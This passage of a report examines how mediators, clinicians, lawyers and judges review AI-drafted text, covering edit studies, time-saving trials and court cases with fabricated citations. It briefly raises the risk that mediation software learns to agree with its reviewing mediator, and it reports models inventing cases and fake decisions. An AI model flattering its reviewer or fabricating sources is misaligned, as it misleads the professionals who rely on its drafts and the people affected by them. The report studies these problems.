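Ivy also gave the example of the agreement that can take seven hours to draft. In it, a couple keep owning a house together and decide years later whether to sell it or let one buy out the other. She compared the text to a flowchart because each choice leads to further conditions. A model could save a lot of typing, and the mediator could check the draft by following each branch to its end, but a missing branch is harder to find. If the draft does not cover what happens when neither can afford to buy, the couple may discover this in ten years, when they no longer have a mediator.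 Eleven of the 21 often write agreements that can go to a court and become binding, so a mistake in one can do more harm than a clumsy chat message.

The most popular request was also the least settled. Sophie, a divorce mediator, often meets people who overestimate their chances in court. She feels she cannot tell them so, but thinks an AI could give them a probability. However, a figure can cause problems because it is hard to withdraw once everyone has seen it. In one of Lina's cases, an AI suggested a settlement figure, which "became a bit of a problem" because the negotiation got stuck around it.

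A mediator's review might have kept that figure from reaching the parties. But review also conflicts with Sophie's idea of a second voice that can say what she can't. Once she has checked a probability, approved it and sent it, it is hard to present it as somebody else's opinion. If she passes it on unchecked, the parties receive a number that nobody has taken responsibility for.

### Three imagined assistants

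Garcia Ayala and colleagues then designed three AI agents, each in response to a difficult case from the interviews, but did not build or test them. The designs were meant to show what might go wrong, and all three agents would do more than write drafts.

The planning agent helps mediators agree on an approach beforehand, then listens to the session and privately alerts them when they depart from it. It was based on a case in which Caleb was mediating between Central American and Armenian students at a school. His junior colleague Jose joked with the Central American students in Spanish slang, then started to scold them, and the Armenian students withdrew. The agent could have warned Jose, but sometimes a session needs mediators to depart from the plan, and they would have to deal with the alert at the most delicate moment. Caleb saw the slang as part of the problem, while Garcia Ayala and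 colleagues, in their critique of the agent, call it a necessary way to build rapport. Anyone designing software to enforce a plan has to choose between these views.

The visualization agent shows each side's position on a screen and suggests terms that both might accept. Noah, a business mediator, wanted help with lawyers who come to fight rather than settle. An extreme demand would stand out on the chart without Noah having to criticise anyone. But the chart would also make the demand look like a serious position and agreement look further away. If Noah removed the demand, he would visibly be taking sides.

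The screening agent interviews the parties separately and looks for signs of domestic violence. Ana, a divorce mediator, sometimes accepts cases involving violence because the victim wants to end the marriage quickly and knowingly gives up some legal advantages. An agent that stops every risky mediation would remove that option. The agent could also mistake a calm abuser for the reasonable party and a frightened victim for the unstable one. Existing screening tools detect as few as 30% of cases, and the design assumes that a future agent would do better.

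Garcia Ayala and colleagues argue from these cases that AI would change rather than remove mediators' hidden work, such as chasing signatures and keeping their temper, because mediators would also have to oversee the agent. This is a prediction, and nobody has measured the extra work. The prediction seems more convincing for an agent that intervenes during a session than for a draft agreement that the mediator can read the next morning.

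They also argue that a model that helps a mediator write any kind of draft has to favour somebody's idea of a good result, whether that of the lead mediator, the co-mediator, the parties, the institution or whoever pays. These ideas can conflict even when everyone acts in good faith. A company that charges per agreement has a reason to build software that favours quick settlements, which suit whichever party can decide fastest. If developers instead judge the software by how satisfied mediators are, it may learn to agree with the mediator, who reviews the drafts and would then be the person least likely to notice the bias.

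Garcia Ayala and colleagues end by proposing a more modest use of AI, in which the mediator could ask it narrow questions, such as whether a transcript contains any evidence of coercion or what might happen if one party refuses the terms. The mediator would then judge the answers instead of managing an agent that judges for them.

### Why these drafts are hard to check

A mediator can check a date or a price in a draft against the chat, but there is no similar source for checking neutrality. "Jane, would you accept half the price?" may be accurate and polite, but it asks only Jane to give something up. John and Jane will read the same sentence differently, and the mediator has to imagine both readings. The mediator may also share the draft's bias. Jose trusted his own judgment while the Armenian students were losing confidence in him, and a draft that reflected his view would have looked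 fine to him.

Bias can also build up over several messages that are each harmless. In Bergen and Kraus's first study, the checking module rejected only 2.6% of messages, yet the conversations contained almost twice as much affirmation as a human mediator's. The module let these messages through because a little encouragement is reasonable in any one of them. A mediator who approves drafts one at a time could miss a similar buildup, for instance if seven of the last ten messages asked John to compromise and three asked Jane.

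Private sessions also make it hard to decide what to give the model. Thirteen of the 21 interviewees hold caucuses, or private talks with each party, because people admit things there that they would never say in front of the other side. If the model receives notes from both caucuses, its draft may reveal one party's secret to the other, even indirectly. For example, Jane may infer from a suggested payment of exactly €4,000 that John has named his limit. If the model receives only the joint discussion, it may miss the most important fact in the case. Ivy once led a 30-minute session that seemed to go well, but afterwards the husband wrote to her that his wife was verbally abusive and that they could not continue together. A summary of the session alone would have described a promising start. Mediators' duties of confidentiality also limit what they may give to a model.

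The mediators in Hale and Gratch's study could see how many points each party had assigned to each issue, which no real mediator can. In the benchmark by Yun and colleagues, the model is given only the shared background and the conversation and has to infer the rest. Working mediators usually have only part of this information, which they are allowed to use but not repeat.

An intervention's effect also depends on its timing. Yun and colleagues found that two of the models that responded fastest to a loss of agreement were among the least effective, because they spoke often without changing much. Interventions worked better early on when the parties were emotional or competitive, and later when there were three parties or a long history, perhaps because a summary is more useful once there is more to summarise. With LLMediator, the mediator controls the timing by deciding when to press the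 button, but a draft can go out of date while the mediator reads it. This hardly matters in a slow chat, but in a room where people are shouting, a mediator who spends a minute checking a suggested question may find that the conversation has moved on and that they missed the reason why.

Finally, most of a mediation draft has no reference answer to check it against. If a medical note lists the wrong dose, a researcher can count the error and see whether the doctor corrected it. Mediation has some errors of that kind, such as a wrong date in an agreement. For the rest, researchers have measured what raters prefer, how the parties feel, or how close the parties come to agreement. *Robots in the Middle* discusses the problem and does not treat the human messages as a standard of correctness. Without a standard, it is difficult to say that a mediator has missed something. Given the same draft,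 one good mediator may delete a proposal that another would make more specific.

Even agreement is an unreliable measure of success. Mae, who handles small claims and workplace conflicts, is satisfied if two people leave on neutral terms. Another interviewee, Stephen, described a divorce in which the husband "wanted the wife on the street". Stephen intervened and pressed him until the terms were fair. If the wife had given in at the start, the case would have counted as a complete success when measured by consensus.

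## What do clinicians change in drafted notes, and do they save time?

A doctor can check most sentences in a drafted note against what they and the patient said, but a mediator has no such source for judging whether a draft is neutral. Researchers can therefore compare the draft with the signed note, list the doctor's changes, and sometimes check them against the transcript. They have also measured how long thousands of clinicians spend on notes, because hospitals introduced ambient scribes largely to cut paperwork.

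### From the consultation to the signed note

At OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, the cardiologist opens the patient's record on a desktop computer and uses a phone as the microphone. The cardiologist asks whether the patient minds the computer listening, then starts recording. According to *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a draft appears in the record 15 to 60 seconds after the conversation ends, and the software deletes the audio a week later.

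This scribe works inside the hospital's record system, so the model can also draw on the patient's chart. If the patient mentions only a "diuretic", the draft can give the drug, dose and frequency from the medication list. This is useful, but the doctor then has a second source to check, because a chart can list a drug that the patient stopped taking months ago.

Other scribes run separately from the patient record. At Singapore General Hospital, clinicians set up their own templates and copy the finished draft into the record by hand. At the University of California, Irvine, the clinician picks which drafted sections to insert: the history of the illness, the physical exam, the results, or the assessment and plan.

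Before signing, the clinician compares the draft with what they remember of the visit. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, say clinicians should always check medications, doses, allergies, left and right, whether the patient has or lacks a symptom, and the assessment and plan. The Amsterdam cardiologists want doctors to read every line. They admit that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but found this unsafe with AI drafts because nobody expects the kinds of mistakes they contain. For example, one draft had a Dutch phrase meaning "patient reports no fun" in place of the heart drug *nebivolol*.

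### Mostly facts, with a caveat about how to count

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final notes from 200 visits at Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two commercial scribes. A program marked every word the clinicians had inserted, deleted or replaced, 1,804 changes in all. The researchers grouped these changes with their surrounding sentences into 713 edits and labelled each by its content. An edit could have several labels, so the labels' shares add up to more than 100%.

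| What the edit concerned | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% | Deletes "EEG not done" |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" becomes "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump" becomes "Keppra 500 mg" |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% | "epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | Adds an earlier visit to a kidney specialist |
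| Social context | 17.8% | Adds "lives with spouse" |
| Name, age and other identifiers | 8.8% | Corrects a misspelled name |
| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% | "pain" becomes "myalgia" |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% | "right arm" becomes "R arm" |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% | "due to" becomes "likely due to" |
| Politeness and rapport | 3.1% | Adds that it was a pleasure to see the patient |

Clinicians changed clinical facts far more often than wording or tone. The coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain, but the top and bottom rows of the table are too far apart for this to affect their order.

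However, not every factual edit corrects an error. "Cramping at night" adds a detail to a statement that may already have been true. Guo and colleagues compared two texts without checking the recording, so they couldn't distinguish a dose the model got wrong from one the doctor never said aloud. They also selected only notes that contained edits, so their figures can't show how many drafts clinicians sign unchanged, which would matter to anyone worried about careless review.

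In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the same group asked 30 Irvine clinicians why they edit. Of these, 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned adding the precision that their specialty needs, 25 mentioned billing and legal requirements, and 26 wanted a shorter or more professional note. Style hardly features in the table, though, probably because the earlier study had no label for shortening or reorganising. A doctor who cut a rambling sentence about a headache was recorded as editing a symptom. Some of the edits to "facts" were probably attempts to make the note readable.

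In interviews, clinicians gave reasons for their edits that a comparison of texts can't show. When a doctor asks a patient about "black stool", the draft repeats the phrase instead of saying that the patient denies melena, the medical term. One clinician prescribes some drugs for an overactive bladder, but the draft links them to repeated urinary infections, which makes the treatment look wrong. Several clinicians complained that the model turns "possibly" into a firm diagnosis. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the disease appears later.

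Clinicians would still need to make some edits even if the draft captured every conversation perfectly, because some notes need details that nobody said aloud. Before approving spine surgery, for example, an insurer may require the note to show that the patient tried physical therapy for a certain number of weeks. For billing, oncologists need more detail about consent than they would naturally say to a patient. A scribe with access to the chart could supply some of these details, but a model that works only from speech could not.

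The interview paper cites an earlier quantitative analysis by the group, which found that clinicians edit drafts frequently and that the amount varies by section of the note, specialty and personal style. A hospital that judges a scribe by the number of edits would therefore also be measuring its doctors' habits.

### What Melbourne's emergency doctors put back

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) had the transcript as well as the draft and the final record. They offered a scribe to 63 doctors at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne, and 20 of them used it, for 248 patients over four weeks. At least one author is affiliated with NexusMD, the company that makes the software.

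The doctors made 872 additions and 271 deletions. The researchers used a language-model method to check whether the information in each addition was already in the transcript, even in different words. It was there in 722 cases, or 83%. Most additions therefore restored something that the doctor or patient had said and the model had left out.

The share was highest for additions to the "impression" (95.5%), where the doctor records what is probably wrong with the patient, and lowest for additions to the management plan (76.7%). Perhaps doctors were still deciding on treatment after the recording had stopped. A missing diagnosis is serious, but a phrase that a doctor restored was not necessarily left out in error, because doctors differ about what belongs in a summary.

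Half of the notes gained at least 50 words, a lot for drafts with a median length of 168, but the median number of deleted words was zero. One explanation is that the model omitted much more than it fabricated, which fits the error counts from other studies. Another is that doctors add what they remember but are less thorough about removing what is wrong. The Melbourne data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers looked only at text that had changed. The study is good evidence of which omissions doctors repaired, but it would have missed any errors they left in the record, such as a wrong dose.

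The word counts also need some caution because they don't add up. Doctors added 18,140 words to drafts totaling 44,589 and deleted 2,274, which should leave 60,455, but Akhlaghi and colleagues report 54,140 in the final notes. They acknowledge that their automated method may miscount edits slightly, but this difference is more than 10% of the final text.

### The condition for saving time

A draft saves time only if this sum comes out positive:

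time saved = writing time − (reading time + checking time + editing time)

Checking here means comparing the draft with the conversation, the chart or the doctor's own memory. Suppose a doctor needs 8 minutes to write a note from scratch, or 2 minutes to read a draft, 3 to check it and 2 to edit it. The draft then saves 1 minute. Skipping the check raises the saving to 4 minutes, and possibly more, because a doctor who doesn't look for errors finds fewer to correct and so spends less time editing.

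In this example, 3 of the 4 minutes apparently saved come from work the doctor didn't do. A hospital that measures a 4-minute saving might conclude that the scribe is very efficient, but a careful doctor would have saved only 1 minute.

The condition also explains why the same software helps one person and not another. Patterson, Kovacs and Lees (2025), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, report a pilot in which two trainee doctors in Halifax, Canada, documented home visits to palliative patients both by dictating a note and by editing an AI draft. One doctor saved a significant amount of time with the AI drafts. The other saved almost none, but was faster than the first with both methods and so had less writing time to save. With only 17 comparisons, the pilot is little more than an illustration. It also leaves out of the comparison two abandoned drafts that would have needed over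 an hour of editing, which makes the scribe look better than it was.

Editing takes substantial time even with better drafts. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a clinician who can write the whole note in 4 minutes would lose time by editing a draft instead.

The Melbourne study's time saving is an estimate that leaves out the time needed to check drafts. Akhlaghi and colleagues calculated that typing the final notes at 52 words a minute would take 17.4 hours, and that generating, reading and editing the drafts would take 10.3 hours, a saving of 7.1 hours. They assumed a reading speed of 238 words a minute, typical for an adult reading ordinary text. That allows about 45 seconds to read each draft and no time to compare it with anything. The saving is 1.7 minutes per note, so a check of that length would cancel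 it. The calculation also leaves out the time a doctor spends thinking while typing a note from scratch, and including it would favour the scribe. Because the study didn't time anyone, we can't say which omission matters more.

### What happens to documentation time in practice

Estimates of how much time scribes save can depend heavily on the comparison used. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Physicians without a scribe also became faster over the same period, going from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so scribe users' time fell by only about 12 seconds more per visit. In a study of 19 clinicians who used their scribe in more than 60% of visits, documentation time was 1.8 minutes lower per visit, but such frequent users don't represent everyone who might receive the tool.

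Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*. They followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in time spent by clinicians without a scribe from the change for those with one.

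Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, a fall of about 10%. That is one minute per patient for a clinician with 16 half-hour appointments. Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

Clinicians who used the scribe more often saved more time. Adopters who used it in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation time, but only 32% used it that often. Clinicians in primary care saved 26.9 minutes, and those in surgical specialties saved 7.0. At four of the five institutions, clinicians chose whether to take part, so adopters may have differed from non-adopters in ways that the statistical analysis could not adjust for.

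Trials that assign scribes at random avoid most of this problem. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports one with 238 physicians in 14 specialties. For two months, a third of them used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third used its rival Nabla, and a third worked as usual. Compared with working as usual, time per note fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result could easily be chance.

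The physicians used either scribe in only about 30% of visits, which lowers the average saving. If Nabla's whole effect came from the visits where they used it, the saving in those visits would be nearly a third. But that figure would apply to the visits they chose, and they may have avoided the difficult ones.

In the other trial, reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) randomly divided 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin into three groups. The groups received a scribe called Abridge at different times, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Haimovich and Fazel report that time on notes fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) per day. This result held when the researchers removed extreme values, but an apparent fall in after-hours work did not.

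All of these studies rely on logs from the record system. Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, point out that logs may count a clinician as working on a note whenever its window is open, so they sent observers into the consulting rooms of nine experienced scribe users in Singapore. Across 169 consultations, the clinicians spent 5.3 minutes per patient on documentation without the scribe and 4.5 minutes with it. Seven of the nine were faster with the scribe. The total time per patient, including preparation and the note, hardly changed (13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it), but the clinicians looked at their patients for 77% of the consultation instead of 70%.

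Emergency doctors seem to save a similar amount of time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that doctors spent 73 fewer seconds on documentation per patient when they used a scribe, after adjusting for the type of case. The doctors decided when to use the scribe, and the measure covered only work during the shift.

Claims of larger time savings often depend on a narrower measure, such as documentation time alone. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the encounter, but the whole encounter, including review of the draft, was not significantly shorter. In Amsterdam, the gap between patients grew slightly because the cardiologists had to wait for the draft and check it.

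Together, the controlled studies suggest that a typical user saves roughly 10 to 20 minutes per working day, though some people save much more and others nothing. Institutions have to decide how to use that time. Rotenstein and colleagues found that adopters had half an extra visit per week, worth an estimated $167 a month per clinician. Haimovich and Fazel warn against turning saved minutes into extra appointments before anyone understands the effect on workload and safety. If a doctor saves 16 minutes but has to see another patient, they have no more time to check drafts than before.

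### Feeling better without being much faster

Clinicians report larger benefits than those measured in the logs. *For the record* cites a multi-site survey in which the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. In the Wisconsin trial, the share with high work exhaustion was 56.1% without the scribe and 35.4% with it. More clinicians reported high professional fulfilment with the scribe, but that result did not meet the trial's threshold for significance.

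The Los Angeles trial suggests that time savings are not the main reason physicians' exhaustion and perceived workload improve. Physicians with DAX saved no measurable time, yet both measures improved at least as much as with Nabla. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-institution study, told RheumNow that the modest time savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout", though her study did not measure burnout.

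Perhaps writing a note is less tiring when clinicians don't have to do it while listening to the patient. Interviews after the Wisconsin trial support this. The ten practitioners interviewed described less stress and more attention to the patient, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away. But everyone in these trials knew whether they had the scribe. People who volunteer for one may hope to feel better with it, and those still waiting may feel worse, so surveys probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

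Clinicians' own estimates of time are a separate measure. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, a study in a European hospital group, used the time clinicians recalled spending on documentation as its main outcome, and the large number of notes doesn't make their recall more accurate. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one physician estimated that the tool saved 15 minutes a day, while another called it "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". Both may have described their own experience accurately.

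It matters that doctors feel less burdened, even if they save little time, because exhaustion harms both them and their patients. But this relief is poor evidence of how carefully they review the drafts. A doctor who trusts the draft and skims it will probably feel less burdened than one who checks each line against the conversation.

### Saved minutes or skipped checks?

To tell whether clinicians review drafts efficiently or not at all, researchers would need to time the review separately and check whether the signed note is correct. None of the studies above does both. Tan and colleagues come closest on time, because their 4.5 minutes include generating, reviewing, editing and transferring the draft. However, the observers did not time each step separately, so two minutes spent checking the draft would look the same as two minutes spent struggling to copy and paste it. The observers also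 sat in the room, which may have encouraged clinicians to read more carefully than usual.

Akhlaghi and colleagues had the texts needed to study clinicians' changes but did not measure time. Rotenstein and colleagues did measure it, but they had no texts and could not see how clinicians used the time saved. They suggest that clinicians may have spent some of it reviewing documentation for accuracy, which would explain why total record time fell less than documentation time. That is possible, but the difference between the two reductions is under three minutes and within the uncertainty of the estimates.

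The physicians in Los Angeles reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so they must have checked some of their drafts. But doctors can report only the errors they find, so a doctor who never checks will report none, even if the drafts contain errors.

The length of the notes is the strongest reason to take the problem seriously. *For the record* describes several studies in which clinicians spent less time on notes that had become longer, while typing a smaller share of the text themselves. Longer notes should take longer to check. Typing less may have saved more time than the extra checking took, or the clinicians may not have read everything, and the total times fit both explanations. The greater savings among heavy users are similarly ambiguous, because practice makes people better at spotting typical errors but also more willing to trust the draft.

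Logs can at least be used to find drafts that were signed too quickly to have been read in full. At the reading speed that Akhlaghi and colleagues assumed, a 168-word draft takes 42 seconds to read, so a doctor who signs it after 10 seconds has not read it all. A longer time doesn't prove that the doctor read the draft, because a doctor who signs after three minutes may have spent two of them on the phone. Nor does the lack of edits show whether the doctor read it, since the draft may have been correct.

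The time savings above don't necessarily mean that most clinicians skip some checks, because a doctor who remembers the visit can check a short note quickly. The three physicians who verified everything in chronic-disease reports saved no time, but those reports were complex and weren't notes on a conversation the doctor had just had.

A hospital could settle much of this by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings and checking whether the clinicians who save the most time also leave the most errors. It would have to keep the recordings, though. OLVG deletes its audio after a week, and the Singapore system never stores it. Both policies protect patients' privacy, but they also remove the best evidence of whether anyone checked the drafts. Without recordings, researchers can still run experiments in which they plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

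### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Models also draft replies to messages that patients send through hospital portals. The time condition is harder to meet here because the clinician has to read the patient's question and look at the chart with or without a draft. The draft can save only the time spent writing the answer.

The average effect of drafted replies on workload depends on what patients ask and on whether clinicians can ignore the draft when a short answer will do. Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets. A nurse who knows the case could type "Please don't, take paracetamol instead" in 15 seconds, but would need nearly 40 seconds just to read a 150-word draft. For a long question about test results, a draft might save the nurse several minutes.

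The evidence that Haimovich and Fazel review doesn't show what clinicians change in drafts or whether drafts save them time. It consists of a study of 195 questions from a public online forum, in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to a physician's in 78.6% of evaluations. Nobody edited the answers or measured reading time, writing time or workload. The chatbot's answers were substantially longer, which may have pleased the evaluators but would give a clinician more to check. Haimovich and Fazel did not search exhaustively, so they may well have missed measurements made in clinics. They conclude that the forum study justifies only a small supervised trial in which a clinician reviews and edits every reply before it is sent.

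## How do lawyers, judges and arbitrators use drafts, and what happens when checking fails?

Anyone can check a legal citation by looking up the published document it refers to, whereas a doctor needs the patient's chart or a good memory of the visit to find a wrong dose. A fabricated case is therefore one of the easiest errors to find in any professional's draft. Lawyers have nevertheless filed hundreds of documents that cite fabricated cases, and in 2026 courts also found such citations in decisions by an arbitrator and an acting judge.

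### What a lawyer can look up

Suppose a model drafts this sentence for a brief, the written argument a lawyer files with a court: "As *Smith v. Jones* held, a seller who posts fragile goods must insure them." The case is invented for illustration. The lawyer can check in a minute whether the case exists at the place cited and whether any quoted words appear in it. Checking whether the court held that sellers must insure fragile goods takes longer, because the lawyer has to read the decision.

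A lawyer cannot use a database to settle whether *Smith* is the best case to rely on, or whether the client should make this argument at all. The draft may also omit the winning argument, for example that the buyer chose the courier. Reading the draft alone won't reveal that omission, just as reading a medical note won't reveal a symptom that was left out.

Most of the errors that courts record are ones a lawyer could have caught by looking them up. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) presents an analysis by LawDistrict, a vendor, of 3,609 documented errors. LawDistrict classed 53% as citations of cases that don't exist, 20% as false quotations and 26% as wrong descriptions of real cases. These shares don't show which errors models make most often, because opposing lawyers have good reason to report a nonexistent case but none to point out a missing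 argument that would have hurt their own client.

Specialised legal research tools reduce hallucinations by retrieving real documents before the model writes, but they don't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Current versions may do better, but a real link under a sentence still proves only that the case exists, so the lawyer has to open the case to check that it supports the sentence.

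A draft can also fail without inventing anything. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could repair 15 flawed texts, five each of letters to a landlord about a problem in an apartment, contracts of sale and employment contracts. The model asked about what was missing, the researchers answered, and the model wrote a corrected version. None of the corrected versions contained an invented fact, although the researchers counted only entirely new facts as inventions.

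All five letters and four of the five sale contracts followed their instructions, but only one of the five employment contracts did. The employment contract was the strictest task because it used a template with fixed wording, blanks to fill in and a section to include only if the employee had a right to seminar days. None of the employment contracts contained fabrications, so a reviewer who checked only for those would have approved the four that didn't follow instructions.

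Lauritsen and Westermann suggest combining language models with older document software, which fills in templates by fixed rules. The older software would produce the standard clauses, and the model would help only with passages that someone has to compose, such as a client's account of what happened. This should shorten the review, because nobody needs to reread standard wording the model didn't write. But the experiment was very small and involved no lawyers, so it doesn't show whether a lawyer would have noticed the faulty contracts or saved any time.

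### Two checks that failed

In May 2026, a US district judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a lawyer's brief that were misrepresented or missing from the decisions cited. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyer had written the brief with the chatbot Claude, and a law clerk had caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

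The clerk who reviewed this brief found invented quotations, but the lawyer then treated the corrected version as finished instead of checking it as a new draft. The discovery should have made him more suspicious of the remaining quotations, since a model that has invented some may well have invented others.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, according to Charlotin's online database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court and the opposing lawyers challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, mainly because the lawyers had stood by the false cases instead of correcting them. Checking a citation only helps if the lawyer uses a source independent of the model.

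Lawyers who cite fabricated cases don't always lose. The Louisiana judge granted part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some still win because they were right about the substance. Penalties also vary. Langham (2026) counts 524 American cases in the database for 2025, of which 97 led to a monetary sanction and 59 to a disciplinary referral.

### More than 2,000 cases, and no error rate

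Charlotin, a French lawyer, has been collecting these decisions since April 2023. A case normally qualifies if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An allegation by the other side isn't enough, though he makes some exceptions where AI use remained unconfirmed. His database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and more than 2,000 by 28 October, according to Ott (2026), in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*.

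Other trackers count cases differently. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases that same day by including suspected as well as confirmed ones. Charlotin's database listed 59 British cases in June.

The trend is less clear than the total. Langham counts 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July, and calls this a rapid acceleration. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the first quarter was exceptionally high. The fall may also partly reflect a reporting delay, because the database depends on people finding and submitting decisions, and they have had less time to do this for recent ones.

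None of these figures gives the share of AI-assisted documents that contain a fabrication, because nobody knows how many documents are written with AI or how many of those are faulty. If courts notice 500 faulty documents in a year, that would be 5% of 10,000 AI-assisted documents but 0.005% of ten million.

The count of faulty documents is also incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), about a day when Charlotin's database recorded 17 American decisions, gives three reasons: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all those that are noticed, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in the databases that researchers search.

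The count is also a limited measure of how well lawyers review AI drafts. LawDistrict found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, who had no professional to check the draft. And when a lawyer catches a false citation before filing, no database records it. The count therefore shows that review sometimes fails badly, but not how often.

### The AI arbitrator for construction disputes

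In arbitration, a draft can become a binding decision. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) opened an "AI arbitrator" to users on 3 November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties who submit documents and call no witnesses (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

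In cases that use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, the parties check the model's summary of their submissions before it drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the final version. The draft includes references to the record, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

The parties are well placed to catch errors in the summary. Suppose a builder claims €40,000 for extra work and the summary leaves out an email in which the owner approved it. The builder knows the file better than any arbitrator and has a strong reason to complain, so the omission will probably be corrected. But the parties never see the draft award. If the model reads the email correctly but applies the wrong legal rule to it, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes final.

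When the arbitrator starts thinking about the case also matters. In the association's account, the arbitrator's work starts once a draft award exists, although the National Law Review describes the arbitrator as also reading the summary and the parties' comments. If the arbitrator settled the issues or wrote down a provisional view before the model drafted anything, it would be easier to tell whose reasoning the award contains. Neither of the association's descriptions includes such a step.

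The association claims that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It published these figures from its own "early testing" three weeks before the launch, so they can't describe real cases under the new service. It doesn't give the number of test cases or the time arbitrators spent on review. The saving is therefore as ambiguous as the minutes saved on medical notes, because an arbitrator who skims the draft also finishes sooner. The launch statement adds no results from completed cases, but it announces plans to expand to other industries, higher-value claims and, later, disputes with several parties or parties in different countries.

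These plans would make the arbitrator's review harder. In a documents-only case, the arbitrator can compare every factual statement in the draft with the file. When witnesses testify, somebody has to decide whom to believe, and that can't be settled by comparing the draft with a transcript.

### Learned Hand in Los Angeles

Judges in Los Angeles County are trying out AI drafts, and the parties have no say in the matter. In early 2026, the county's court gave about six civil judges access to a program called Learned Hand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the program summarises motions (formal requests to the court) and can draft tentative rulings in a style based on samples of the judge's writing. The pilot costs a little over $300,000 and should still be under way, since the contract runs into early 2027.

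The judges mainly use it for civil motions that involve a lot of reading, such as requests to decide a case without a trial or to approve a class action settlement. Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company behind it, says court systems in ten states use the program. Michigan's Supreme Court began using it in the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal.

The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it as a tentative ruling, and AI-assisted orders go through an independent review before publication. The newspaper's account doesn't identify who does the independent review or what they compare the order with, so it's hard to judge how much protection the review adds. The editing rule prevents a judge from adopting a draft untouched, but a judge could comply by changing a few words, and a good draft may need no changes.

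The program also has a Deep Verify function, which Klapper says checks every sentence of a generated order against the cited case law and gives the judge links to the sources. If it works as he describes, it should catch fabricated cases and many false descriptions of real ones. It can't determine whether a witness's statement is convincing or which of two reasonable readings of a contract is better. The judge may find those parts harder to question when the draft already sounds like the judge's own writing.

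Two critics in the newspaper, the county's district attorney and a judge outside the pilot, worry instead that a judge who reads a tentative ruling too early will be anchored by it. Parties may struggle to raise such objections in a real case. California's court rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but no rule requires them to disclose it, so a party may lose a motion without learning that a model wrote the first draft of the reasons.

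### A school dispute in Johannesburg

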